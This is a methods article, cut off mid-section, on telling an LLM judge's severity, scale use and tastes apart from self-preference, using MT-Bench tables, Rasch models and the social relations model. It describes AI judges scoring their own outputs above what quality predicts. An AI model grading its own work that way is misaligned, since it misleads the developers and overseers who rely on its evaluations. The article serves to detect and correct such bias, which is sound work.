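# Telling a judge's general scoring style from self-preference in LLM-as-judge evaluation

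## What a judge's score is made of

LLM-as-judge evaluation uses a large language model (LLM) to assess text written by language models. Researchers and developers use it because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because most open-ended text, such as a chat reply or medical advice, has no answer key that a program could check it against. The *judge* is the model that assesses the text, and the *target* is the model that wrote it. The same model can be both. When a judge gives its own outputs high marks, those marks alone aren't enough to tell whether it favours its own outputs, the outputs are good, or it gives high marks to every target.

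### Ratings and comparisons

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the practice, describes two ways of using a judge. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and gives it a numerical score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. With either method, the evaluator can add a reference solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

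Rating prompts are usually detailed. The one in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) contains a task description, the instruction given to the target, the target's response, and a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. It may also include a reference answer worth a 5. The judge must write feedback and then give a whole-number score. The evaluator averages these scores over many questions to get the target's benchmark score.

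Both methods have drawbacks. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of targets (5 targets make 10 pairs, 50 make 1,225), while the number of ratings grows linearly. But ratings can miss small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than comparisons do when the evaluator changes the judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also points out that a judge that can only pick the better answer cannot report that both are bad.

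Models end up judging themselves because the strongest models make the most attractive judges and are also the models people most want to rank. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes that were not ties, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another (81%), and benchmark builders widely adopted it as a judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose default judge, GPT-4-Turbo, scored OpenAI's models, including itself. Those models ranked slightly higher than human preferences would have placed them, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower. A judge may show *family preference*, an extra score for models from the same developer or model line, even when it doesn't score its own outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels in which no judge scores its own outputs.

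### The components of a score

The components are easier to see in real scores. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark, and then had each model score all the answers from 1 to 10. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Each column below shows one judge's mean scores, with the mean for its own answers in bold.

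| Target | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | **9.88** | 8.68 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | **8.67** | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | **8.52** |
| Llama | 7.87 | **8.71** | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen | **8.02** | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Part of every score reflects the *quality* of the output. Four of the five judges put Qwen's answers last. Those four differ in many other ways, so their agreement is reasonable evidence that the answers were weaker, but it isn't proof, because judges can make the same mistake. Careful studies therefore look for a *reference score*, a measure of quality that comes from human ratings, other judges, or a known correct answer rather than from the judge under test.

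*Severity* is how strict or lenient a judge is towards all targets alike. Gemini's scores average 9.0 across the five targets and GPT's average 7.6, although both judges scored the same targets on the same questions. *Scale use* is how far a judge spreads its scores, and it is separate from severity. Claude's scores run from 5.99 to 8.68, while Qwen's all lie between 7.87 and 8.02, so Qwen hardly distinguishes the best target from the worst. A judge this flat can still have an unremarkable average, as Qwen does.

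Judges also have *tastes*, which are stable preferences for certain properties of a text, whoever wrote it. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, for example, Claude and GPT-5 graded pairs of answers for political even-handedness with the same grading prompt. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never engaged with the request. Claude marked the same pair down, apparently because it gave more weight to comparable substance on both sides. A taste for length is more common. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher out of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Some of that difference may reflect real quality, since longer answers can be more complete.

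A judge's *general style* consists of its severity, scale use and tastes. *Self-preference* is the amount by which a judge scores its own outputs above what their quality and its general style predict, whatever its motive and whether or not it recognises its own writing. Because self-preference is a remainder, any component left out of the calculation is counted as part of it. Tastes are hard to separate from self-preference because a model may well write in the manner it rewards.

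The last component is noise. A target asked the same question twice may write a better answer the second time, and a judge may score the same answer differently on a second reading. Trivial changes to the prompt have a similar effect. Li and colleagues switched off random sampling in the judge and reversed only the order in which the rubric listed the scores, and GPT-4o changed its score for about 24% of the responses in one dataset. Replacing the numerals 1 to 5 with letter grades changed the scores of 18%. So a judge's severity is, strictly speaking, specific to one model with one prompt.

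Adding questions makes each judge's score for a target more precise by averaging out chance variation in answers and scores, but it doesn't reduce differences in severity between judges. When Zhu and colleagues considered a benchmark run with one judge picked at random, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a target's score.

### Two simple comparisons

Most claims of self-preference rest on one of two subtractions. The first is the *raw self-other gap*, a judge's mean score for its own outputs minus its mean score for all other models' outputs. This gap doesn't control for quality, and a judge that writes better answers than other models should score them higher. The second is the judge's mean score for its own outputs minus other judges' mean score for the same outputs. This controls for quality but not for severity, since a lenient judge will give every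 model's outputs higher scores than other judges do, including its own.

Arithmetic on the MT-Bench scores shows how badly the two can disagree.

| Judge | Own outputs minus its scores for others | Own score minus other judges' scores for the same target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemini | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Llama | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen | +0.1 | +1.1 |

GPT favours itself more than any other judge does by the first column, and not at all by the second. It is a strong target and a strict judge, so its quality raises the first figure and its severity lowers the second. Llama is a weaker target and a lenient judge, so the effects are reversed. Qwen's +1.1 has a different source. Leniency cannot explain it, because Qwen's scores are slightly below the panel's average overall. But a judge that gives every target about 8 will also give 8 to weak answers that the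 other judges put at 6 or 7, and here the weak answers are Qwen's own. Zhu and colleagues note that Qwen ties itself for first place while the panel ranks it last, and call the pattern consistent with self-preference. It is equally consistent with a flat scale, since Qwen's highest and lowest scores are only 0.15 apart, about the margin of error on each.

The same conflict appears with more recent models. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 and ranked them, without being told which model had written which. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers 0.64 points higher than the other judges did, but ranked them above only 30.2% of competing answers. Terra is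 probably a harsh marker whose answers were good (the panel ranked them second overall), and Qwen a generous marker whose answers were weak. The score comparison seems to have got the direction of Terra's self-preference wrong, because Terra ranked its own answers about 2.2 positions higher than the other judges did. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so "good" and "weak" reflect only the panel's judgement.

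Zheng and colleagues (2023) faced this difficulty in early work on LLM judges. They tested whether judges favour their own answers, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, by comparing win rates under LLM and human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The paper concluded that there were too few data and the differences were too small to determine whether the bias existed. It added that a controlled experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Later accounts are often less careful. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) says the 2023 paper treated the higher scores as evidence of self-bias, although that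 paper explicitly declined to draw that conclusion.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues are a better guide to the wider literature. They sort earlier work by the two subtractions and set out what each one misses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, give an example of the problem with quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, but a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. If the panel is right, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a related pattern among ten judges. Models whose work got high scores from all the judges, particularly GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, also gave their own work high scores, so quality accounts for part of the raw gap.

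The uncorrected comparison is still in use. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, infers self-enhancement bias from the average scores that judges gave to three models' responses. The finding may be correct, but such averages cannot establish it without a separate measure of response quality.

### When severity does harm

Severity makes self-preference harder to measure, but it does not always matter to the person running the evaluation. If a single judge scores every target half a point too low, their order stays the same. Zhu and colleagues also ran their five models on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations scored from 1 to 5. As judges, Llama gave an average score of 4.3 and Claude gave 3.2, yet both ranked the five targets identically.

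Differences in leniency matter when there is a pass mark. If a developer required a score of 3.5 on MindEval before releasing a model, four of the five targets would pass with Llama as judge. With Claude as judge, only Claude would pass, though this alone is no sign of favouritism, since three of the other four judges also ranked Claude first. The same problem arises in essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve LLM judges on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and the strictest judge were 219 points apart, enough to decide whether a candidate passes. An institution that checked only correlation would miss this gap, because correlation ignores constant shifts, and by that measure the judges looked nearly the same, with values between .47 and .56.

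Differences in severity also distort rankings when different judges rate different targets. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* warns that a model rated by a lenient judge can then outrank a better one rated by a strict judge. In the extreme case, every model on a leaderboard grades only itself. Such a leaderboard would rank Llama second on the MT-Bench scores, ahead of GPT and Claude. The full panel ranks Llama fourth, about three quarters of a point behind Claude, and Llama's own scores also rank it fourth. Llama would rise to second because it gives every model high scores, without favoring itself.

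Self-preference, by contrast, raises only one target's score, so it can change a ranking even when a single judge scores everything. A small bonus can be enough when competing models are less than half a point apart, as they often are on current leaderboards. On MT-Bench, GPT scored its own answers 0.47 points above Gemini's, while the other four judges all scored Gemini 0.11 to 0.19 points above GPT. GPT was the strictest of the five judges, but strictness lowers both scores and cannot reverse their order. Self-preference could have reversed it, and so could a general preference for the kind of answer GPT writes.

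## Measuring how strict or lenient a judge is in general

Severity affects all of a judge's scores, while self-preference affects only the score it gives itself. An evaluator can therefore estimate severity from the scores the judge gives other models, then check whether its score for itself follows the same standard.

### Comparing a judge with a panel

The simplest method uses a fixed panel of judges unconnected to the judge under test or any of the targets. For each target, the evaluator subtracts the panel's mean score from the judge's score. These differences form the judge's *deviation profile*. Its mean measures severity (a negative mean indicates a strict judge), and its spread measures how much that severity varies across targets.

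Suppose judges X and Y each score four other models and themselves, and the panel gives each judge's own outputs a 6.5.

| Target | Panel mean | Judge X | X's deviation | Judge Y | Y's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.0 | 6.1 | −0.9 | 6.1 | −0.9 |
| Model B | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Model C | 5.0 | 4.1 | −0.9 | 4.1 | −0.9 |
| Model D | 8.0 | 6.9 | −1.1 | 6.9 | −1.1 |
| The judge itself | 6.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 | 6.3 | −0.2 |

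Judge X scores every model, including itself, about one point below the panel, so the 5.5 it gives its own outputs is what its general standard predicts. Judge Y is just as strict with the other four models but gives its own outputs 6.3, only 0.2 below the panel. Y's general standard predicts 5.5 for those outputs, so its score for itself is 0.8 higher than expected, even though it is still below the panel's.

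The severity estimate has to leave out the judge's own outputs, because any extra score the judge gives them would raise the baseline used to measure that extra score. When Y's deviation is averaged over all five targets, it is −0.84 instead of −1.0, and the extra score appears to be only 0.64.

One or two targets are not enough for this calculation. If the evaluator has only Y's score for itself, a deviation of −0.2 could come from a mildly strict judge with no self-preference or from a very strict one that favours itself. Adding model A shows that Y's deviation is 0.7 lower for A than for itself, but Y's severity might vary that much between any two targets, or Y might be unusually hard on model A. Even two other models are far too few to estimate the normal variation well. If deviations follow a bell curve, values of −0.9 and −1.1 for models A and B give a 95% prediction interval of −3.2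 to +1.2 for the next deviation. With all four other models, the interval narrows to between −1.4 and −0.6, and Y's −0.2 for itself falls outside it.

Some judges are not consistently strict or lenient. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions and compared the results with human marking. In their comparison, a judge that marks every model down is like a very strict teacher. Mistral 7B often disagreed with humans about individual answers, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as humans did (a rank correlation of .98). Gemma 2B scored some models above the human figure and others far below it, so its average deviation would not describe how it scored any of them.

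GPT may be an example of Judge Y in the MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues. It scored the other four targets 0.7 to 1.3 points below the other judges' mean, but its own answers only 0.1 below. GPT therefore scored itself about one point higher than its usual strictness would predict, although simply comparing its score for itself with the other judges' scores showed no self-preference. This estimate is rough, partly because GPT was strictest with the weakest targets. The gap falls to 0.7 if the baseline includes only GPT's scores for Gemini and Claude, which the other judges rated about as highly as they rated GPT.

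The panel in that calculation wasn't independent either, since all its members were also targets. The mean for Gemini's answers includes the 9.88 that Gemini gave itself. Dropping that score would remove the most lenient judge from the panel for Gemini's answers only, making the panel stricter for Gemini than for the other targets. The panel should therefore be unrelated to the targets and the same for all of them.

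### The many-facet Rasch model

Deviations in points are hard to interpret near the ends of a scale. A strict judge cannot take a full point off an output that everyone else already gives the lowest score. Educational researchers, who have long had to compare examiners, often use the *many-facet Rasch model*, which the psychometrician John Linacre set out in 1989. It describes the choice between two neighbouring scores, *k* and the score just below it:

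log [P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)] = θ − α − δ − τₖ

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the judge gives the higher of the two scores. The four terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the output. Better outputs make the higher score more likely.
- α, the judge's severity. It applies equally to every output the judge scores.
- δ, the difficulty of the dimension, such as fluency or relevance. High scores may be harder to earn on one dimension than on another.
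- τₖ, the threshold for score *k*. Moving from 4 to 5 may take more than moving from 2 to 3.

All four are measured in logits. If θ − δ − τ₄ equals 1 for an output, a judge with a severity of 0 has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of giving it a 4 rather than a 3, so it gives the 4 in 73% of the cases where it gives one or the other. A judge with a severity of 1 has even odds. Severity has no natural zero, so the analyst has to choose one, usually the average judge or the human ratings.

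This standard form assumes that all judges share the same thresholds and are equally good at telling strong outputs from weak ones. Qwen's nearly uniform scores on MT-Bench would break that assumption. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) addresses this by giving each judge a discrimination parameter as well as a severity. A judge that scores everything about the same has low discrimination. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds a term for each pairing of a rater with a subject, and the variance of one rater's terms serves the same purpose as the spread of a deviation profile. However, the paper is about human raters and assumes that no rater is also a subject, so its method would need changes before it could handle an LLM that scores itself.

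*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) follows the stricter Rasch tradition, in which analysts should not adjust the model to improve a poor fit. It treats poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured.

Analysts check the fit by comparing each score with the score the model predicts. They divide the difference by its expected size, square the result and average the squares for each judge. An average near 1 means that the judge's scores vary about as much as the model expects. Much higher values indicate erratic scores, and much lower ones indicate suspiciously regular scores. One version of the statistic, *outfit*, weights all scores equally, so a few wild scores can dominate it. The other, *infit*, gives more weight to the scores that carry the most information about the judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of Brazilian exam essays,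 infit ranged from .11 to .78. Each judge had written five sub-scores in one response, and these were far more strongly correlated than the model allows. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore uses the model only as a description and checks every conclusion about severity against plain averages.

Judges that all reward the same irrelevant feature can fit the statistical model very well, so a good fit does not prove that their scores track quality. Guerra and colleagues tested four open-weight judges on answers they knew to be right or wrong. The judges gave the right answers a 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, against 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer, even though technical checks on the statistical model had found no problems. Fit statistics also average over many targets, so a judge that departs from its standard only for its own outputs can still have normal fit statistics.

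The statistical model can separate a judge's severity from the quality of the models it scores only if judges score some of the same models. Suppose judge A gives two models an average score of 6, while judge B gives two different models an average of 7. B may be more lenient, or its models may be better. Adding the same amount to A's severity and to the quality of A's models leaves every predicted score unchanged, so more scores of the same kind cannot distinguish the two explanations. Scores from both judges on the same model can, and several shared models make the comparison more reliable. But if the only shared model is A or B itself, any self-preference will look like leniency.

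When every judge scores every target, the Rasch model adds little to simple averages. In the essay audit, all twelve judges scored the same 977 Brazilian essays, and two ways of fitting the model ranked the judges by severity in the same order as the averages did.

### How far judges differ in severity

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues made an early estimate of how strict or lenient LLM judges are. They had eleven language models and two string-matching rules mark answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, then described each judge with two probabilities. The judge gives the true verdict with probability *c*. Otherwise, it accepts the answer with probability *p*, whether or not the answer is right, so a *p* above one half indicates leniency. The judge then accepts right answers at a rate of *c* + (1 − *c*)*p* and wrong answers at a rate of (1 − *c*)*p*, and the researchers can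 calculate *c* and *p* from these two rates.

Thakur and colleagues concluded that judges tended to be lenient, but they also found that the better judges wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. Both can be true when most answers are right. Suppose a judge sees 80 right and 20 wrong answers, and rejects 10% of the right ones and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. It wrongly rejects eight answers and wrongly accepts only four, yet its *p* is two thirds, which indicates leniency. The method needs known answers and yes-or-no verdicts, and one value of *p* per judge cannot show whether the judge is more lenient with some targets than with others.

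The essay audit used twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, each of which scored every essay three times. Its author fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data, although the only evidence of the date is his own records. Measured against the human scores on the 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points lenient and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points strict. Llama was the only lenient judge. Differences between essays on the same question accounted for 57% of the variation in scores, and differences in the judges' severity accounted for 17%. Another 14% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays after allowing for their severity.

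Trained human raters differ much less in severity. The audit also covered 1,400 English essays in four sets, each scored by two trained raters. The two raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the gap between the strictest and the most lenient LLM was 15% to 33%. That comparison is a little unfair because eleven LLMs will usually include more extreme values than two people. Measured more fairly, by standard deviation, the LLMs' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

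All eleven judges were stricter than the human raters on every English set. The least strict, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, scored essays about 12% of the scale below the humans but about 8% above the average of the LLMs, so it would have looked lenient compared with a panel of the other LLMs. This error matters when applying a pass mark but hardly affects the detection of self-preference, because any constant error in the panel's scores cancels out when the evaluator compares one deviation with another.

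The judges' strictness in the audit also depended on essay quality. On the Brazilian essays, judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because essays with very low human marks include some that the humans marked too low by mistake, and any second opinion would tend to be higher. When the English essays were sorted by one rater's scores and the LLMs were compared with the other rater, all eleven judges were still more lenient on weak essays than on strong ones in two of the four sets. The pattern was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth. Where it does occur, a regression that gives each judge its own slope is a better tool than a single severity figure.

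In hate-speech annotation, LLMs differ from people in the other direction. Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of 50,070 social-media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. Nine LLMs answered the same questions about 70 of the comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings and estimated only the LLMs' severities and the thresholds. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person. Because a high score here means a hateful comment, a rater with low severity is quick to call a comment hateful, and a content moderator would probably call that rater strict.

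Across a wider group of 33 LLMs, more capable models tended to be more severe (a correlation of .52), and models from the same developer could differ widely. People wrote the comments and the essays, so self-preference could not affect the severity measurements in either study. However, neither study shows how the same judges would treat text from other models.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (October 2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They fitted one Rasch model to these ratings and another to ratings from eight people, then examined the scores that each Rasch model predicted badly. After the correction for severity, the LLMs and the people agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a rank correlation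 of .37, or .69 between human experts and the larger LLMs). They hardly agreed about which ones were hard to score, with a correlation of about .09 in both comparisons.

By Cong and colleagues' measure, 75% of the factual-consistency ratings were hard for LLMs and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Removing judges with poor fit statistics did not change this contrast. A large difference between a judge's score for its own output and the predicted score therefore isn't proof of favouritism, because the judge may struggle with that kind of text.

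### Whether severity is stable

If severity were a fixed trait, an evaluator could measure it once and subtract it ever after. The evidence is mostly against this.

A judge's severity varies with the question it is answering. Sachdeva and Boudol tested 90 LLM-question pairs, and in 30 of them the LLM departed significantly from its overall severity. All nine LLMs were especially quick to apply the general label "hate speech", while most were more reluctant to find dehumanisation, violence or calls for genocide. The LLMs seem to read the severe questions more literally than people do. Severity also varies with the group a comment attacks, with significant departures in 82 of 126 LLM-group pairs. All nine LLMs were more likely to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted. Self-preference is mathematically the same type of departure, with the judge's own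 outputs as the group.

A judge's sub-scores can also be too closely linked because one overall impression influences them all, which examiners call *halo*. The essay audit's planned test suggested that LLMs might be more prone to halo than trained people, but it compared Portuguese sub-scores from LLMs with English sub-scores from humans. When the LLMs scored the same English essays on the same traits as the two human raters, none showed more halo than the more affected human. The audit treats the question as open. In a test with six of the cheaper judges, asking for each sub-score in a separate request roughly halved the halo. If a judge scores five dimensions in a single response and favours its own output on all of them, those five scores may be no more informative than one.

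A judge's severity stays about the same across similar tasks but can change considerably when the tasks differ more. In the Brazilian data, which covered eight essay questions, changes in a judge's severity from question to question made up only 1% of the variation. The judges ranked differently on English essays. Sonnet 4.6 went from strictest to sixth of eleven, and Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, became the fifth strictest. Llama 4 Maverick scored below the human raters by 39% of the scale on one English set and 8% on another. Language, rubric, scale and type of essay all changed at once, so the audit cannot identify the cause. It did test the form of the rubric separately, by having judges give the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five sub-scores. That change alone shifted severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores,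 depending on the judge.

The prompt also affects how strict a judge looks. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the judges' order of severity (a rank correlation of .89), but rewording the English one changed it more (.56). Reversing the order of the ten hate-speech questions made most LLMs less inclined to call comments hateful, and the change was significant for the four least capable. GPT-OSS 120B was affected most, with its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers falling by almost half. Leaving the answer key out of the prompt makes judges look stricter with right answers and more lenient with wrong ones. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, right answers averaged 3.91 without a key and 4.90 with one, while wrong answers averaged 2.32 without a key and 1.60 with one.

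Even the choice of numbers on a five-point scale can change how well a judge agrees with human ratings. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Llama and Qwen models rate the coherence of news summaries on scales numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The rank correlation between Qwen2.5 14B's ratings and human ratings was .47 on the 1-to-5 scale and .31 on the 2-to-6 scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from .26 to .43.

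This *score-range bias* arises because models favour particular numbers. Qwen2.5 7B favoured 2 on both the 0-to-4 and the 2-to-6 scale, which makes it look moderate on the first, where 2 is the middle score, and extremely strict on the second, where 2 is the lowest. Llama models of two sizes both favoured 4 on the 2-to-6 scale. Fujinuma found a similar shared preference among the Qwen models, but the evidence from the smallest is weak because about 98% of its responses contained no usable score, and he recorded those as the lowest score on the scale. Such shared preferences are another reason to keep models from the judge's own family off the panel. They may also weaken in larger models, since the preference for 2 was weaker in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than in the 3-billion one, but he tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

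Updating a model can change how severely it scores by more than many evaluators would expect. The essay audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
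| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied even within one developer's models. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. An evaluator who used Sonnet 4.5 to score competing models and Sonnet 4.6 to score Sonnet's own outputs could easily mistake that second change for a bias against its own outputs. All the judges ran through one cloud service, so some of the difference may come from how the service runs the models. The service also withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only eleven judges scored the English essays.

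Random variation between runs was a much smaller problem. Turning off random sampling changed a judge's average score by 9 points at most.

The remedy is to measure severity again whenever the task, the prompt or the model version changes. Rescoring the same 20 essays with the old and the new version was usually enough to detect four of the five changes in the table, and detecting the smallest took about 100. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, correcting for severity removed only a small part of the error. Without any correction, a judge was typically 191 points away from the human score for an essay. Subtracting its average deviation on 10 human-scored essays reduced the error to 167 points, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about individual essays, which a correction for general strictness cannot remove.

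## Separating judge, target and self-preference in a table of ratings

A deviation profile needs a panel of judges that are not also targets, and many experiments have no such panel. Instead, the same group of models answers the questions and scores the answers. The result is a square table with a row for each judge, a column for each target, and the self-scores on the diagonal. The evaluator has to separate severity, quality and self-preference using that table alone. Psychologists have analysed such tables since the late 1970s, because friends and colleagues can also rate one another and themselves.

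### The same problem in people

The *social relations model*, which the psychologist David Kenny developed with Larry La Voie, splits one person's rating of another into three effects. *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception* (Kenny, 2020) gives the example of a music fan, Dave, who thinks Beyoncé is talented. Dave's *perceiver effect* is how much more talented he finds singers in general than the average fan does. Beyoncé's *target effect* is how much more talented fans in general find her than the average singer. The *relationship effect* is what remains of Dave's opinion after both effects are removed.

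For language models, the perceiver effect is the judge's severity with the sign reversed, so a lenient judge has a positive effect. The target effect is the quality of a model's outputs as the judges collectively see it. The relationship effect is the *interaction*, the part of a score that belongs to one pairing of judge and target:

score = average + judge effect + target effect + interaction

The Rasch model makes a similar split in log-odds instead of points, but its standard form has no interaction term.

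Kenny and La Voie built their model for ratings of other people. Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) extended it to self-ratings, hoping to settle a long dispute about whether flattering illusions about oneself are healthy. They argued that the dispute had lasted because researchers used two definitions of self-enhancement. Under the first, from Leon Festinger's theory of social comparison, self-enhancers see themselves more positively than they see others. Under the second, from Gordon Allport's work on self-insight, they see themselves more positively than others see them. Of the two simple comparisons in research on LLM judges, the raw self-other gap uses Festinger's definition, and comparing a judge's score for itself with other judges' scores for it uses Allport's.

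*Self as the Target and the Perceiver* (Kwan, Diaz and colleagues, 2011), a later review, shows that Festinger's and Allport's definitions of self-enhancement can give opposite results. In its example, four friends audition for a university singing group. One of them, Avani, says afterwards that she sang badly and that the other three were much worse. The judges give her 10 out of 10 and her friends 6, 6 and 8. Avani is a self-enhancer by Festinger's definition, because she rates herself above her friends. By Allport's definition she underrates herself, because she rates herself lower than the judges do. Festinger's definition doesn't account for her having sung better than her friends, and Allport's doesn't account for how harsh she is about everyone.

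The solution was to treat a self-rating like any other rating, with the same person as perceiver and target:

self-rating = average + perceiver effect + target effect + unique self-perception

Festinger's definition removes only the perceiver effect, and Allport's removes only the target effect. Kwan and colleagues removed both and used the remainder to measure self-enhancement. On this measure, people who self-enhanced were psychologically better adjusted, did worse in their work, and got on with others about as well as anyone else, so each side of the dispute had some support.

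### A worked table

Three models, A, B and C, each score all three models' outputs. The self-scores are in bold.

| Judge | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **8** | 7 | 6 |
| B | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | **5** |

A gives itself 8 and the others an average of 6.5, so its raw self-other gap is +1.5. The other judges also give A an average of 6.5, so the second comparison also gives +1.5. For B both figures are 0, and for C both are −0.5. The two methods give the same results, which suggest that A favours itself and C underrates itself.

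Both are wrong about A and C. Judge B scores C's outputs two points below A's (5 against 7). If judge C saw the same difference in quality, it would score its own outputs two points below the 6 it gives A, which is 4. It gives itself 5. In one line, its self-preference is

(5 − 6) − (5 − 7) = +1

The first bracket is how far C rates itself below A, and the second is how far B rates C below A. Each bracket is a difference between two scores from the same judge, which removes that judge's severity. Subtracting the second bracket from the first removes the difference in quality between C and A. Using A as the comparison judge and B as the comparison target also gives +1.

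The same calculation for A gives 0. A scores itself 8 because it is the most lenient judge and the best target, and each of the two simple comparisons removes only one of those advantages. C is the strictest judge and the weakest target, so neither comparison shows its extra point.

Larger tables offer many such comparisons, and it is easier to estimate all the effects together. Hayashi, Kimura and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Role of Big Five Personality Traits in Audio-Visual Rapport Estimation*, a study of how friends rate their conversations with one another, give the standard formulas for judge and target effects when nobody has rated themselves. Adding the two effects for one model to the average gives the score that its general standard predicts for its own outputs:

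predicted self-score = [(*n* − 1)(*G* + *R*) − *nM*] / (*n* − 2)

Here *n* is the number of models, *G* is the mean score the model gives the others, *R* is the mean score it receives from them, and *M* is the mean of the scores off the diagonal. For C, *G* and *R* are both 5.5 and *M* is 6, so the prediction is 2 × 11 − 18 = 4. The predictions for A and B are 8 and 6, equal to the scores they gave themselves.

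C is a full point stricter than the average judge, but its mean score for the others is only half a point below *M* because that mean excludes C's own weak outputs. C therefore scores a better set of outputs than A and B do when each scores the others. Adding C's two deviations from the average would give the wrong result because it ignores this difference, which the formula corrects for.

The formula also shows that the method needs at least three models. With two models the denominator is zero, because two scores off the diagonal can't distinguish a strict judge from a weak target. With three models there are six such scores and five quantities to estimate (the average, two judge effects and two target effects, since each set of effects must sum to zero), which leaves one score to check the fit. With ten models, 71 scores are left for that check.

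Those spare scores matter because an interaction on the diagonal is not necessarily self-preference. Judges also disagree about particular models when neither judge is scoring itself. In the worked table, the six scores off the diagonal fit the additive pattern perfectly, so C's extra point stands out. If the other interactions were also about a point, C's would be unremarkable. If each cell contained only one rating, the extra point could be chance.

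### Keeping self-scores out of the averages

A common shortcut is *double-centring*. The analyst takes each cell, subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole table. When those means include the diagonal, the result for C's self-score is

5 − 5.33 − 5.33 + 6.11 = 0.44

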